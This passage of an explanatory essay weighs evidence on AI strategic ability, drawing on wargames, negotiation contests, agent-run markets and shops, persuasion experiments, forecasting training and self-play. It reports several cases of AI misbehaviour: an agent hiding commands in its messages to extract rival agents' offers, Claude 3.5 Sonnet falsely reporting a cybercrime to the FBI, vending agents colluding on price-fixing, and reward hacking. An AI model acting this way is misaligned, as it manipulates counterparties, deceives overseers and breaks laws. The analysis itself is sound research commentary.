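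A different formula could reverse the ranking. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne's formula scores this as a slow loss for one side. If the formula had given most of its points for avoiding nuclear war, this would have been one of the best results in the study.

History can't show which formula is right, because no great power has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis with another. There are therefore no cases that show which choices lead to war and which prevent it. The study is good evidence of how three models behaved under particular instructions, but it can't show that Claude was the best strategist of the three. The models' written reasoning, about 780,000 words, gives other researchers plenty to examine.

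Even the models' behaviour may depend on how the game is designed. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The earlier studies, including Payne's, had led League and Dawson to expect escalation, but at first the two sides avoided war for several turns, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons.

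Another way to judge models is to compare their choices with those of experts, as Lamparth and colleagues did in 2024 with national security experts and an imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and failed to allow for differences between opponents. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

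These comparisons also measure only how closely a model resembles experts. If the experts were too cautious, a more aggressive model might have chosen better, and the exercise could not have shown it. In poker, the chips DeepStack and Pluribus won could show that their departures from professional habits were sound, but a crisis simulation has no comparable test for a model that departs from expert opinion.

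### Bargaining between agents

A negotiation is easier to score, because the two sides either agree on terms or walk away. Companies already use AI to negotiate. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 Walmart began using a program made by Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts. The MIT-led researchers held a competition to find out what makes an AI negotiator successful.

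The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for an AI agent. Every agent then negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared only the instructions.

The agents bargained over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. In the chair sale, every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer, although both lost out if they failed to agree on a price. The other two negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a candidate who cares mainly about salary could accept an earlier start date, which matters more to the recruiter, in return for higher pay. Vaccaro and colleagues measured each agent's own gain, the total gain for both sides, the other side's satisfaction and the number of turns.

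They also had another language model rate how much each set of instructions stressed warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, they earned fewer points per deal but more points per negotiation on average. For example, a warm agent that closed nine deals in ten negotiations at 50 points each would average 45 points per negotiation, while a cold one that closed seven at 60 points each would average 42.

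Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but those deals were worth less to the two sides combined. These are correlations, because the entrants chose their own instructions. People who wrote warm instructions may also have been better at writing instructions in general.

The agent with the best combined results prepared before it negotiated. It was instructed to work out its goals, the importance of each issue, the worst price it would accept, the other side's likely priorities and a strategy, and to keep this analysis hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value, the 93rd for its own share and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

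The agent that took the largest share for itself hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the other agent then proposed something worse, the first agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular book on negotiation. Its opponents' satisfaction was in the bottom 4%. A human negotiator would be unlikely to obey a hidden command, so the highest score against other AI agents may be weak evidence of how well an agent would bargain with people.

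Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, in 1,550 negotiations, but did not have enough data to rank the agents. People's ratings of their experience correlated with the AI agents' ratings at 0.54. This suggests that people and agents react to some of the same things, but it is not evidence that the winning agent would get a good price from a person.

### A market with real goods

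Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which people sold their own belongings, unlike that competition, where nobody owned the chair. The company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. An agent for each employee then negotiated on the company's messaging system without asking for the employee's approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

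Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods, in which nobody had to hand anything over. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opus made about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

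The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one of the mixed markets and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. They also rated the deals as equally fair. Sellers can tell from a price how well they did only if they know what else they could have got. Anthropic could detect the difference because it had sold the same goods several times with different agents, which an ordinary seller can't do.

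Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices asked by the sellers who gave them. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, but its entrants had days to refine detailed strategies, while the employees made brief remarks in an interview. The competition was also large enough to detect much smaller effects.

The agents in Anthropic's market were all versions of Claude, and the people they represented were colleagues with little money at stake. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model gets better prices than a weaker one, but it doesn't show how either would do against a professional buyer negotiating a large contract.

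### Running a shop

A shopkeeper has to make hundreds of related decisions, and a mistake in one month can reduce the next month's profits. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation of this kind of work. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It chooses the stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to take advantage of it, some deliveries never arrive and some customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

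Models had trouble with the original version. After its profits fell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a cybercrime that had not happened and emailed the FBI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*. Futurism reported that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average in the new version, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, almost eight times what Opus 4.6 earned. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimate doesn't come from people playing. But the simulation has an exact scoring rule, so the lack of one can't explain the shortfall. A scoring rule and a simulator help a program only if it can practise with them, and a general language model that hasn't trained on the task has to rely on what it already knows.

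Another version puts several agents in charge of competing machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's $8,000, because competitors change how much a machine can earn.

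The agents behaved rather like Diplomacy players, who make agreements and break them when doing so helps them. But price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and a real company could face heavy fines for it. A score based only on the year-end account balance can reward an agent for behaviour its owner would not want.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real shops. In Project Vend, it worked with Anthropic to have Claude run a small business in Anthropic's office. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. People at Andon Labs restocked the machines and helped with orders for a fee when an agent asked.

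Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones. They could message the agents to request new products or place special orders, so the agents had to handle requests that nobody had listed in advance. Results from a real machine are also harder to interpret. Andon Labs can run the simulated year five times from the same starting point and average the results, but it can't repeat a real year. If a real machine's sales rise, the cause could be the agent, the season or a new team on the same floor.

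There is little information about how much recent real shops have earned. The news tracker Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, an agent Andon Labs has tested in physical retail, made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, but it doesn't give the costs or the period. It also reports that Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity. The accounts don't show what the publicity was worth, so we can't tell whether this was a mistake. Real money is a better measure than a formula in a simulation, but someone still has to decide how long to wait before counting it and how much to value a good reputation.

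### Persuading people

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by asking people their views before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this in experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, a person or an AI model argued by text message for a position on British policy, and the listener rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

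The AI models moved opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than members of the public did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. They beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not make them significantly more persuasive.

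Most of the models' advantage seems to have come from giving more information. The models answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

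The models could also persuade people to give money away. In another experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that current models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

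The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on opinions from the human persuaders, or any effect on donations from either the models or the humans.

These results make Cicero, which was less persuasive than people in 2024, a poor guide to how persuasive AI is now. But the new experiments don't show that a current model could persuade a rival at Diplomacy. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants risked little by agreeing, while a Diplomacy player who trusts the wrong message can lose the game. Long messages full of facts may also be less persuasive about whether an ally will attack next turn, because the other player can't check that in advance.

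## Which ingredients need a scoring rule and a simulator

Language models can bargain and persuade without a scoring rule, but AlphaGo Zero and Ataraxos got their strength from millions of scored games. The table divides these and the other programs into ten ingredients. The last column lists what could replace the rules in an open-world contest.

| Ingredient | Programs that used it | Does it need the rules? | Possible substitute |
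|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list of legal moves | All the game programs | Yes | Options that experts or a language model think of |
| Final score | All programs trained by self-play | Yes | Expert-written payoffs, an AI judge or real outcomes |
| Cheap replay | All programs trained by self-play | Yes | A learned simulator |
| Counterfactual review of moves not made | Libratus, DeepStack, Pluribus; within a single turn, DORA, Diplodocus and Cicero | Yes | A learned simulator that predicts how rivals would have reacted |
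| Value function | AlphaGo Zero, DeepStack, DORA, Diplodocus, Cicero, Ataraxos | For training | Forecasts from a model trained on real outcomes |
| Human data | DipNet, Diplodocus, Cicero, general language models | No | None needed, but records of similar contests must exist |
| Inference of hidden facts | DeepStack, Pluribus, Ataraxos | Partly | Past cases in which the truth came out |
| Decision-time search | AlphaGo Zero, Libratus, DeepStack, Pluribus, DORA, Diplodocus, Cicero, Ataraxos | Yes | A learned model of consequences, or written reasoning |
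| Randomised play | Pluribus, Ataraxos, ARMOR, PROTECT | Only to find the right proportions | Expert-written payoffs |
| Fluent language | Cicero, general language models | No | None needed |

### What the rules supply

A game program never has to invent a move, because the rules define them all. Pluribus could ignore most bet sizes because similar bets have similar effects. Brown and Sandholm note that betting $200 is little different in practice from betting $201. But in a trade war, an option that everyone overlooked may be nothing like the ones they considered. A language model can suggest options that people missed, but there is no way to check that its list is complete.

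The final score and easy replay are most useful together. A program training by self-play has both, so it can try a move thousands of times and learn from the average result. The contests in which researchers have tested language models often offer only one. Payne could rerun his simulated nuclear crises, but he had to invent the score. Andon Labs can measure the results of its real shops in money, but it can't rerun a month under the same conditions.

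Counterfactual review, which Pluribus used to evaluate its choices, also requires knowing every player's strategy. Brown and Sandholm say this review distinguishes Pluribus's training method from those behind the Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs. A company that raises its prices and loses customers doesn't know how many it would have lost anyway, or what its competitors would have done if it had waited.

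A value function needs the rules only during training, but training requires many game results. Cicero's developers had about 100,000 final results from human games and still used self-play to generate more. No archive has records of 100,000 comparable wars or peace talks with an agreed score for each.

Decision-time search needs a prediction of what each move leads to, and a faster computer can't make up for wrong predictions. The amount of computation matters less than it used to. AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol in 2016, while Pluribus used two processors.

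Some people plan well without an exact simulator. The psychologist Gary Klein studied commanders of firefighting companies. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain that the commanders could do this because they had learned patterns from more than a decade of fires and exercises. A language model that reasons in writing does something similar, and its plans also depend on how much it has learned about consequences.

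### What works with fewer rules

Records of human behaviour exist for real contests as well as for games. They matter most where a program needs people's cooperation, and training on them also keeps its language understandable. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs trained by self-play did well at their task but used language that people couldn't interpret. However, the records of real contests are patchy, because governments may keep diplomatic papers secret for decades and companies rarely publish their negotiations.

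To infer hidden facts, a game-playing program needs a complete list of possibilities and a simulator that reveals the truth after each guess, and the game's rules provide both. An intelligence service has neither, but it can still weigh several explanations of what a rival is doing.

Randomised play already works outside games, as the airport and port patrols show. A computer can draw a random number without knowing any rules, although how often it should choose each option depends on the payoffs. The method suits decisions that come up every day, but a government would find it hard to tell voters that it had used a random number to make a decision about war.

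Fluent language transfers most easily to the real world, and current models are far more fluent than Cicero was. But a planner chose what Cicero asked for, and that planner relied on the rules of Diplomacy.

### Experts and AI judges as scorekeepers

Expert-written payoffs are the substitute with the longest record of practical use. A program can be much better than the experts at working out what follows from these payoffs, but its estimate of the damage from an attack is only as good as theirs. Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo), make a broader version of this objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that if people rate an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate.

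This limit may lie somewhat above the experts' own level. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula removes the errors that come from judging the same information differently on different days. The chess models that outplayed their sources benefited from a similar effect. But a formula keeps any mistake the expert makes consistently.

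An AI judge can rate many plans in minutes, so a program can generate a large number of them and pick the one with the highest rating. Suppose it writes 100 plans whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge would pick the best plan, which would be worth about 2.5 on average.

If the judge makes random errors that also have a spread of 1, the ratings have a spread of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, and the top rating averages 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Variance is the square of the spread, so only half of the variance in the ratings comes from real differences between plans, and the winning plan is worth on average half its rating, or about 1.8. If the errors have a spread of 3, the ratings have a spread of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16, and the top rating averages 7.9. Only a tenth of the variance then comes from real differences, so the winning plan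 is worth about 0.8.

| Spread of the judge's errors | Apparent value, best of 100 | True value, best of 100 | True value, best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

So it is better to choose from 100 plans with the more accurate judge than from 10,000 with the less accurate one. The larger search also gives a more misleading rating, about 12 for the winning plan. Averaging the ratings of nine judges with independent errors would cut the spread of the errors from 3 to 1. Nine copies of one model would help much less, because they would share many of their errors.

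A judge's blind spots can do more damage than its random errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would be a disaster because of a flaw that earns it the judge's highest rating. A set of 100 plans would include such a plan about 10% of the time, and a set of 10,000 almost always would, so more searching would make the chosen plan worse.

Training against an AI judge carries the same risk. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) warns that simply maximising a judge's score can lead a model to exploit the judge's errors, write degenerate text and lose variety. A common remedy is a penalty for departing from the original model, similar to the one in piKL. The penalty reduces these problems but also restricts how much the model can change its existing behaviour.

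A model may learn shortcuts even when its reward depends on the right answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. The reward combined correctness with a score for formatting. Reinforcement learning alone consistently led to reward hacking, meaning the model raised its score without doing the task properly. The researchers had to train the model on examples of sound reasoning before using reinforcement learning.

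Noam Brown is more optimistic about tasks with no simple test of success. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), he gives the example of OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes research reports. Brown considers it extremely good at this, even though no formula can score a report. He argues that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and that this is enough to improve the model.

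That is a fair reply to the claim that AI can improve only at mathematics and code. It applies less well to strategy, because a reader can check a report's sources but can't tell from a war plan whether the enemy will react as predicted.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Silver and Sutton would replace people's advance judgements with grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. They acknowledge that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended real problems. But they expect agents acting in the real world to have plenty of signals to learn from, including profits, sales and energy use.

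An agent that follows a single signal could still go wrong, as Microsoft's Tay and the price-fixing vending machines showed. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, and that the user's reported satisfaction could then be used to correct the combination. This might work for fitness, where a user can complain within a week, but a country may not discover for years that its government was pursuing the wrong goal.

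One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that a program can go far beyond the human examples it starts with. But a proof checker is an exact scoring rule, which AlphaGo Zero also had and a diplomat does not.

Another of their examples is an agent that tries to reduce global warming and receives rewards based on measurements of carbon dioxide. The measurements are real, but one agent's decisions would hardly affect them, and any effect would take years to appear. Brown told Latent Space that slow feedback may be the strongest reason to expect AI progress to take a long time, and pointed out that it takes years to learn whether a drug extends people's lives.

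### How many results it takes

Even an accurate score is little help for learning if there are too few results. In no-limit hold'em, a player's winnings over 100 hands have a standard deviation of about 100 big blinds, so the standard error of the player's average after N blocks of 100 hands is about 100/√N. Suppose the player has an edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, about the same as Pluribus's. For this edge to equal two standard errors, √N has to be 40, which means 1,600 blocks, or 160,000 hands.

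That would take 192 days at the pace of Pluribus's first experiment. Even then, the measured result would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

A national leader might make a few dozen comparable decisions about whether to threaten, negotiate or back down. Suppose there are 36, each with a good or bad result, and an average leader gets good results half the time. A leader would need 24 good results, or 67%, to finish two standard errors above average. A leader who got good results 60% of the time would need about 100 decisions to finish that far above average.

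AIVAT could remove much of the luck from poker results because its users knew the probability of every card, but nobody knows the probability that a crisis would have ended differently. A program would face the same shortage of results when learning to advise a leader and when showing that its advice was better than a person's. It could get more results by advising many leaders, if their decisions were similar enough to compare.

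### When experience teaches

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Kahneman and Klein began with opposite views of expert intuition because Klein had studied its successes and Kahneman its failures. They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment with regular patterns and enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people need immediate and accurate feedback.

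Nurses in neonatal intensive care met these conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection in a baby before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. He and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

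They compare war to poker, because the outcome is uncertain but good moves reliably improve the chances. They consider long-term political forecasts closer to guesswork. If they are right about war, it contains patterns that a program could learn. Getting enough practice is hard, though, because a general fights few wars, while a poker player can play hundreds of hands in a day. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on decision-making, raises the same doubt about mergers, since a manager may get clear feedback on very few of them in a career.

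Frequent feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story about a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and then predicted who would fall ill. His predictions were always right because his hands were spreading the disease.

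A political adviser could make a similar mistake. Suppose the adviser predicts that a neighbouring country will attack, the government mobilises its army, and the alarmed neighbour attacks first. The prediction came true, so a program trained to predict outcomes would receive a reward for it.

Hogarth and colleagues call a learning environment kind if the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they use it, and wicked if it doesn't. Ataraxos had a very kind environment because it practised almost exactly the game it later played. A program that trains in a simulated war and then advises a real army has a wicked environment wherever the simulation is wrong. Its training would not reveal the mismatch, however many simulated wars it fought.

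### Practising on the news

Weather forecasters work in a "kind" environment, according to Hogarth (quoted in Didau, 2015, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*), because they get prompt, accurate feedback and their forecasts don't change the weather. Researchers now give language models similar practice with news events. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the basic method. A model is given only information available before an event, gives a probability, and receives a reward once the outcome is known, so nobody has to label the answers by hand.

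The reward often comes from the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A model that estimates the chance at 80% gets its best expected score by forecasting 80%, which discourages exaggeration.

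In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues built a training environment from more than 2,100 resolved questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They trained a small language model to search for evidence before answering, and filtered out pages published after each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, the model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Such a small difference could easily be chance, and newer Claude models had come out by then. Still, training on real outcomes made a small model forecast about as well as a much more expensive one.

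One problem with this kind of training is that a model may already have seen the answer to a resolved question in its training text, as Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. They recommend testing models on questions that were still open during training. Another problem is that outcomes are a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can be right and a careful forecast wrong. Some researchers therefore reward models for following a written checklist of good practice. A checklist gives immediate feedback, but someone has to choose its items, and its errors don't average out over many questions as luck does.

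The larger problem is that forecasting is only part of strategy. If a model predicts whether two countries will sign a treaty by June, we will learn the answer whatever it predicts. But a strategist needs to know whether they would sign if one of them offered to withdraw its troops, and we find that out only if that country makes the offer.

If countries usually offer to withdraw when they are already losing, a model trained on past cases may wrongly learn that such offers lead to bad terms. Cicero's imitation model made a similar mistake when it treated Russia's thanks as evidence of a real agreement.

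Even so, a good forecaster could partly replace a value function. It could estimate how a crisis is likely to develop from its current state under each of several plans, and a person or another program could compare the estimates. The comparison would be less reliable for original plans that might surprise a rival than for plans that resemble many past cases.

### Learned simulators

A learned simulator is a model trained to predict the results of trials that are too expensive or impossible to run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses one to train a model that proposes AI experiments. Running every proposal would cost too much, so a second language model predicts how much each would help, and the first model's reward is based on that prediction. The researchers give the predictor records of real experiments to make it more reliable. They have few such records, so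 they also add new proposals with predicted results. If the predictor overrates some type of experiment, adding its predictions to the records could reinforce the error. A laboratory can at least run the best proposals to see whether they help.

Strategy also needs a simulator of people, and an ordinary chatbot may be a poor one. *OdysSim* (2026) attributes this to the training that makes chatbots helpful, which also tends to make them behave like assistants. A negotiator who practised against such a model might be badly prepared for someone stubborn, bored or vindictive.

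Specialised models imitate people better than general-purpose ones. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a small model trained to simulate the users of AI systems. It scored 94.0 on an index of how closely its conversations matched those of real people, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. On a broader test of simulation, it led by only 65.7 to 64.9. The first index covers features such as personality, language style, technical skill and pacing. A simulated rival could match a real one on all of these and still accept an offer the real one would refuse.

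Checking whether a simulated person is realistic is also hard. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade simulated customers. For some measures, the grading criteria had also served as rewards in training, so high scores partly show that the training worked as intended. People checked 500 samples for each measure and largely agreed with the AI's grades. *Back in Style* (2026) warns that tests on simulated users can misrepresent how well an agent would do with real users.

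Brown thinks specialised simulators may become unnecessary. He used to believe that programs needed an explicit model of other players, but he now expects language models to learn about other people's motives as they become more capable, without a separate component. The small gap on the broader test fits this view, although the larger gap in matching real conversations suggests that special training still helps.

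A planner can also exploit its simulator's mistakes, as Ataraxos's search did when it had no penalty for straying from the move network. A simulated president would probably be much less accurate than Ataraxos's simulated opponents, so a program could easily find a plan that works only on the simulated president.

### What self-play should aim for

Brown sees a parallel between AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then became stronger through search, and language models, which learned from human text and then improved by reasoning at length. Self-play later made Go programs far stronger than people, and many researchers hope it will do the same for language models.

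Brown told Latent Space that the comparison fails here because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which self-play can aim for an equilibrium. Outside such games, he says, this defensive strategy is no longer useful, and it is unclear what self-play should aim for. When he began working on Diplomacy, he expected the approach from poker to work, but he found that the program had to adapt to the other players, as someone at a table of French speakers should switch to French.

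Brown's clearest example comes from mathematics. Suppose one model writes problems and another tries to solve them, and the writer wins whenever the solver fails. The writer can win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is difficult but teaches nothing interesting. Rewarding the writer when the solver succeeds half the time doesn't fix this. Amplify Partners' *Self play and autocurricula in the age of agents* reports Brown's objection that the writer could then flip a coin and ask which side it landed on.

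Researchers have found rewards that avoid some of these traps. In Absolute Zero, a system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, the problem-writer loses points for impossible problems and earns more for those that the solver rarely gets right. The system improved at mathematics and coding without outside examples. But it still depends on an exact test of success, because a code executor checks every problem and answer.

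Skills from simple games may also be useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. This improved the models' results on eight reasoning tests by up to 10% and worked better than training on 25,000 games by expert players. The results are evidence that self-play can improve general reasoning, but the tests did not measure whether the models had become better at handling rivals or allies.

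Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, although nothing guaranteed that self-play would work there. Brown and Sandholm concluded that self-play with search can produce superhuman strategies in some games with many players. But poker offers few chances to cooperate, and the same approach did poorly in seven-player Diplomacy. Pluribus's success therefore doesn't refute Brown's argument or show how to tell in advance where self-play will work.

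The best reply to Brown is that the target doesn't have to come from self-play. Diplodocus learned from human games how other players behave, and used self-play to find good moves against them. Brown himself has suggested a similar aim. According to *Lecture 06* (2025), notes on a talk he gave at Berkeley, the right goal may be a "population best response", the strategy that does best on average against the people a program is likely to meet.

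A population best response gives self-play a clear target outside zero-sum games, but finding one requires an accurate, up-to-date model of the people involved. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best response to people who slightly favour rock, but only until they notice. In a war or a large negotiation, the population may be a single leader, and a diplomat preparing to meet a new foreign minister may have only a dozen past decisions to study. Brown says that a good poker player can work out how an opponent plays within a dozen hands, while programs in the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. He thinks the number has fallen since, but that learning from so few examples is still a big challenge.

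## How much room there is above the best human strategists

A program could learn everything there is to learn from past conflicts and still do only slightly better than the best people. If wars and mergers depend mostly on luck and facts nobody can find out, a great general or chief executive may already be close to the limit of what skill can achieve. Some researchers think people are near that limit, while others expect AI to far surpass them.

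### The case for a large advantage

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop. One is strategising, which *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) describes as the ability to make long-term plans to achieve distant goals. Bostrom also distinguishes three ways a machine could surpass human intelligence: thinking faster, combining many minds or thinking better. Chess and Go programs improved so much after they overtook the human champions that nobody can now compete with one running on an ordinary laptop. If AI can improve that far beyond the best human strategists too, human plans would have little chance against an AI with different goals.

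Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast of AI agents able to take control from people, imagined in *What 2026 looks like* (2021) that AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy in 2025. Cicero came out in late 2022, and *Introducing AI 2027* lists the date among the things he got wrong.

The forecast was too cautious about Diplomacy, but Kokotajlo doesn't treat Cicero as a sign that strategic AI arrived early. He told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had expected developers to produce useful agents by training language models on games. The agents did appear in 2025, but developers had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research, so general agents didn't develop from Cicero.

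He also said that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched people only when they didn't know they were playing a program. That may be too harsh, since Cicero also outscored people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, where the players did know. But copies of Cicero filled more than half the seats, so those games don't show how a single copy would do against six people who knew it was a program and could unite against it.

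### The case for diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science. They doubt that it will have a large advantage in long-term strategy, because the world is harder to predict further into the future. They compare this to weather forecasting, where heavy computation does much better than simple rules for the next few days but no better than the seasonal average for a date far enough ahead.

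A program's lead over a person in predicting a chain of events can grow and then shrink as the chain gets longer. Suppose the program foresees each step correctly 90% of the time and the person does so 80% of the time. The program's lead is 10 percentage points for one step. For five steps it is 26 points, since the program gets the whole chain right 59% of the time and the person 33%. For 30 steps the lead is only 4 points, because both almost always get at least one step wrong.

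Barak and Edelman compare a company that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to one run entirely by AI. They argue that an AI adviser can justify a decision, such as selling at a loss, by its effect on something people can measure, such as market share. To do better, an AI chief executive would need a strategy so intricate that nobody could check it, and the company would have to follow it on trust for years before seeing results. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

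Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

The same data can support the opposite view, that ability matters more as decisions get bigger. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 standard deviations above average, and those with 25 to 249 employees scored 0.6, although larger companies may just have more candidates to choose from. We can also infer little from differences among Swedish men about a program that could read everything its competitors have published.

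Barak and Edelman have a better point about what good executives contribute, which is often an instinct for which measure should come first, such as market share or short-term profit. Predictions can show what the company would give up with each choice, but the choice also depends on what the owners want.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander quotes at length in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), that AI can far outdo people only where human limitations matter a great deal, as in chess. They say many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading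 people to act against their own interests.

The Brier score, which researchers also use to train forecasting models, makes the idea of irreducible error exact. If an event has a true probability p and somebody forecasts f, then:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. When the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. A mistake of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score, so even a large improvement in judgement may barely change it.

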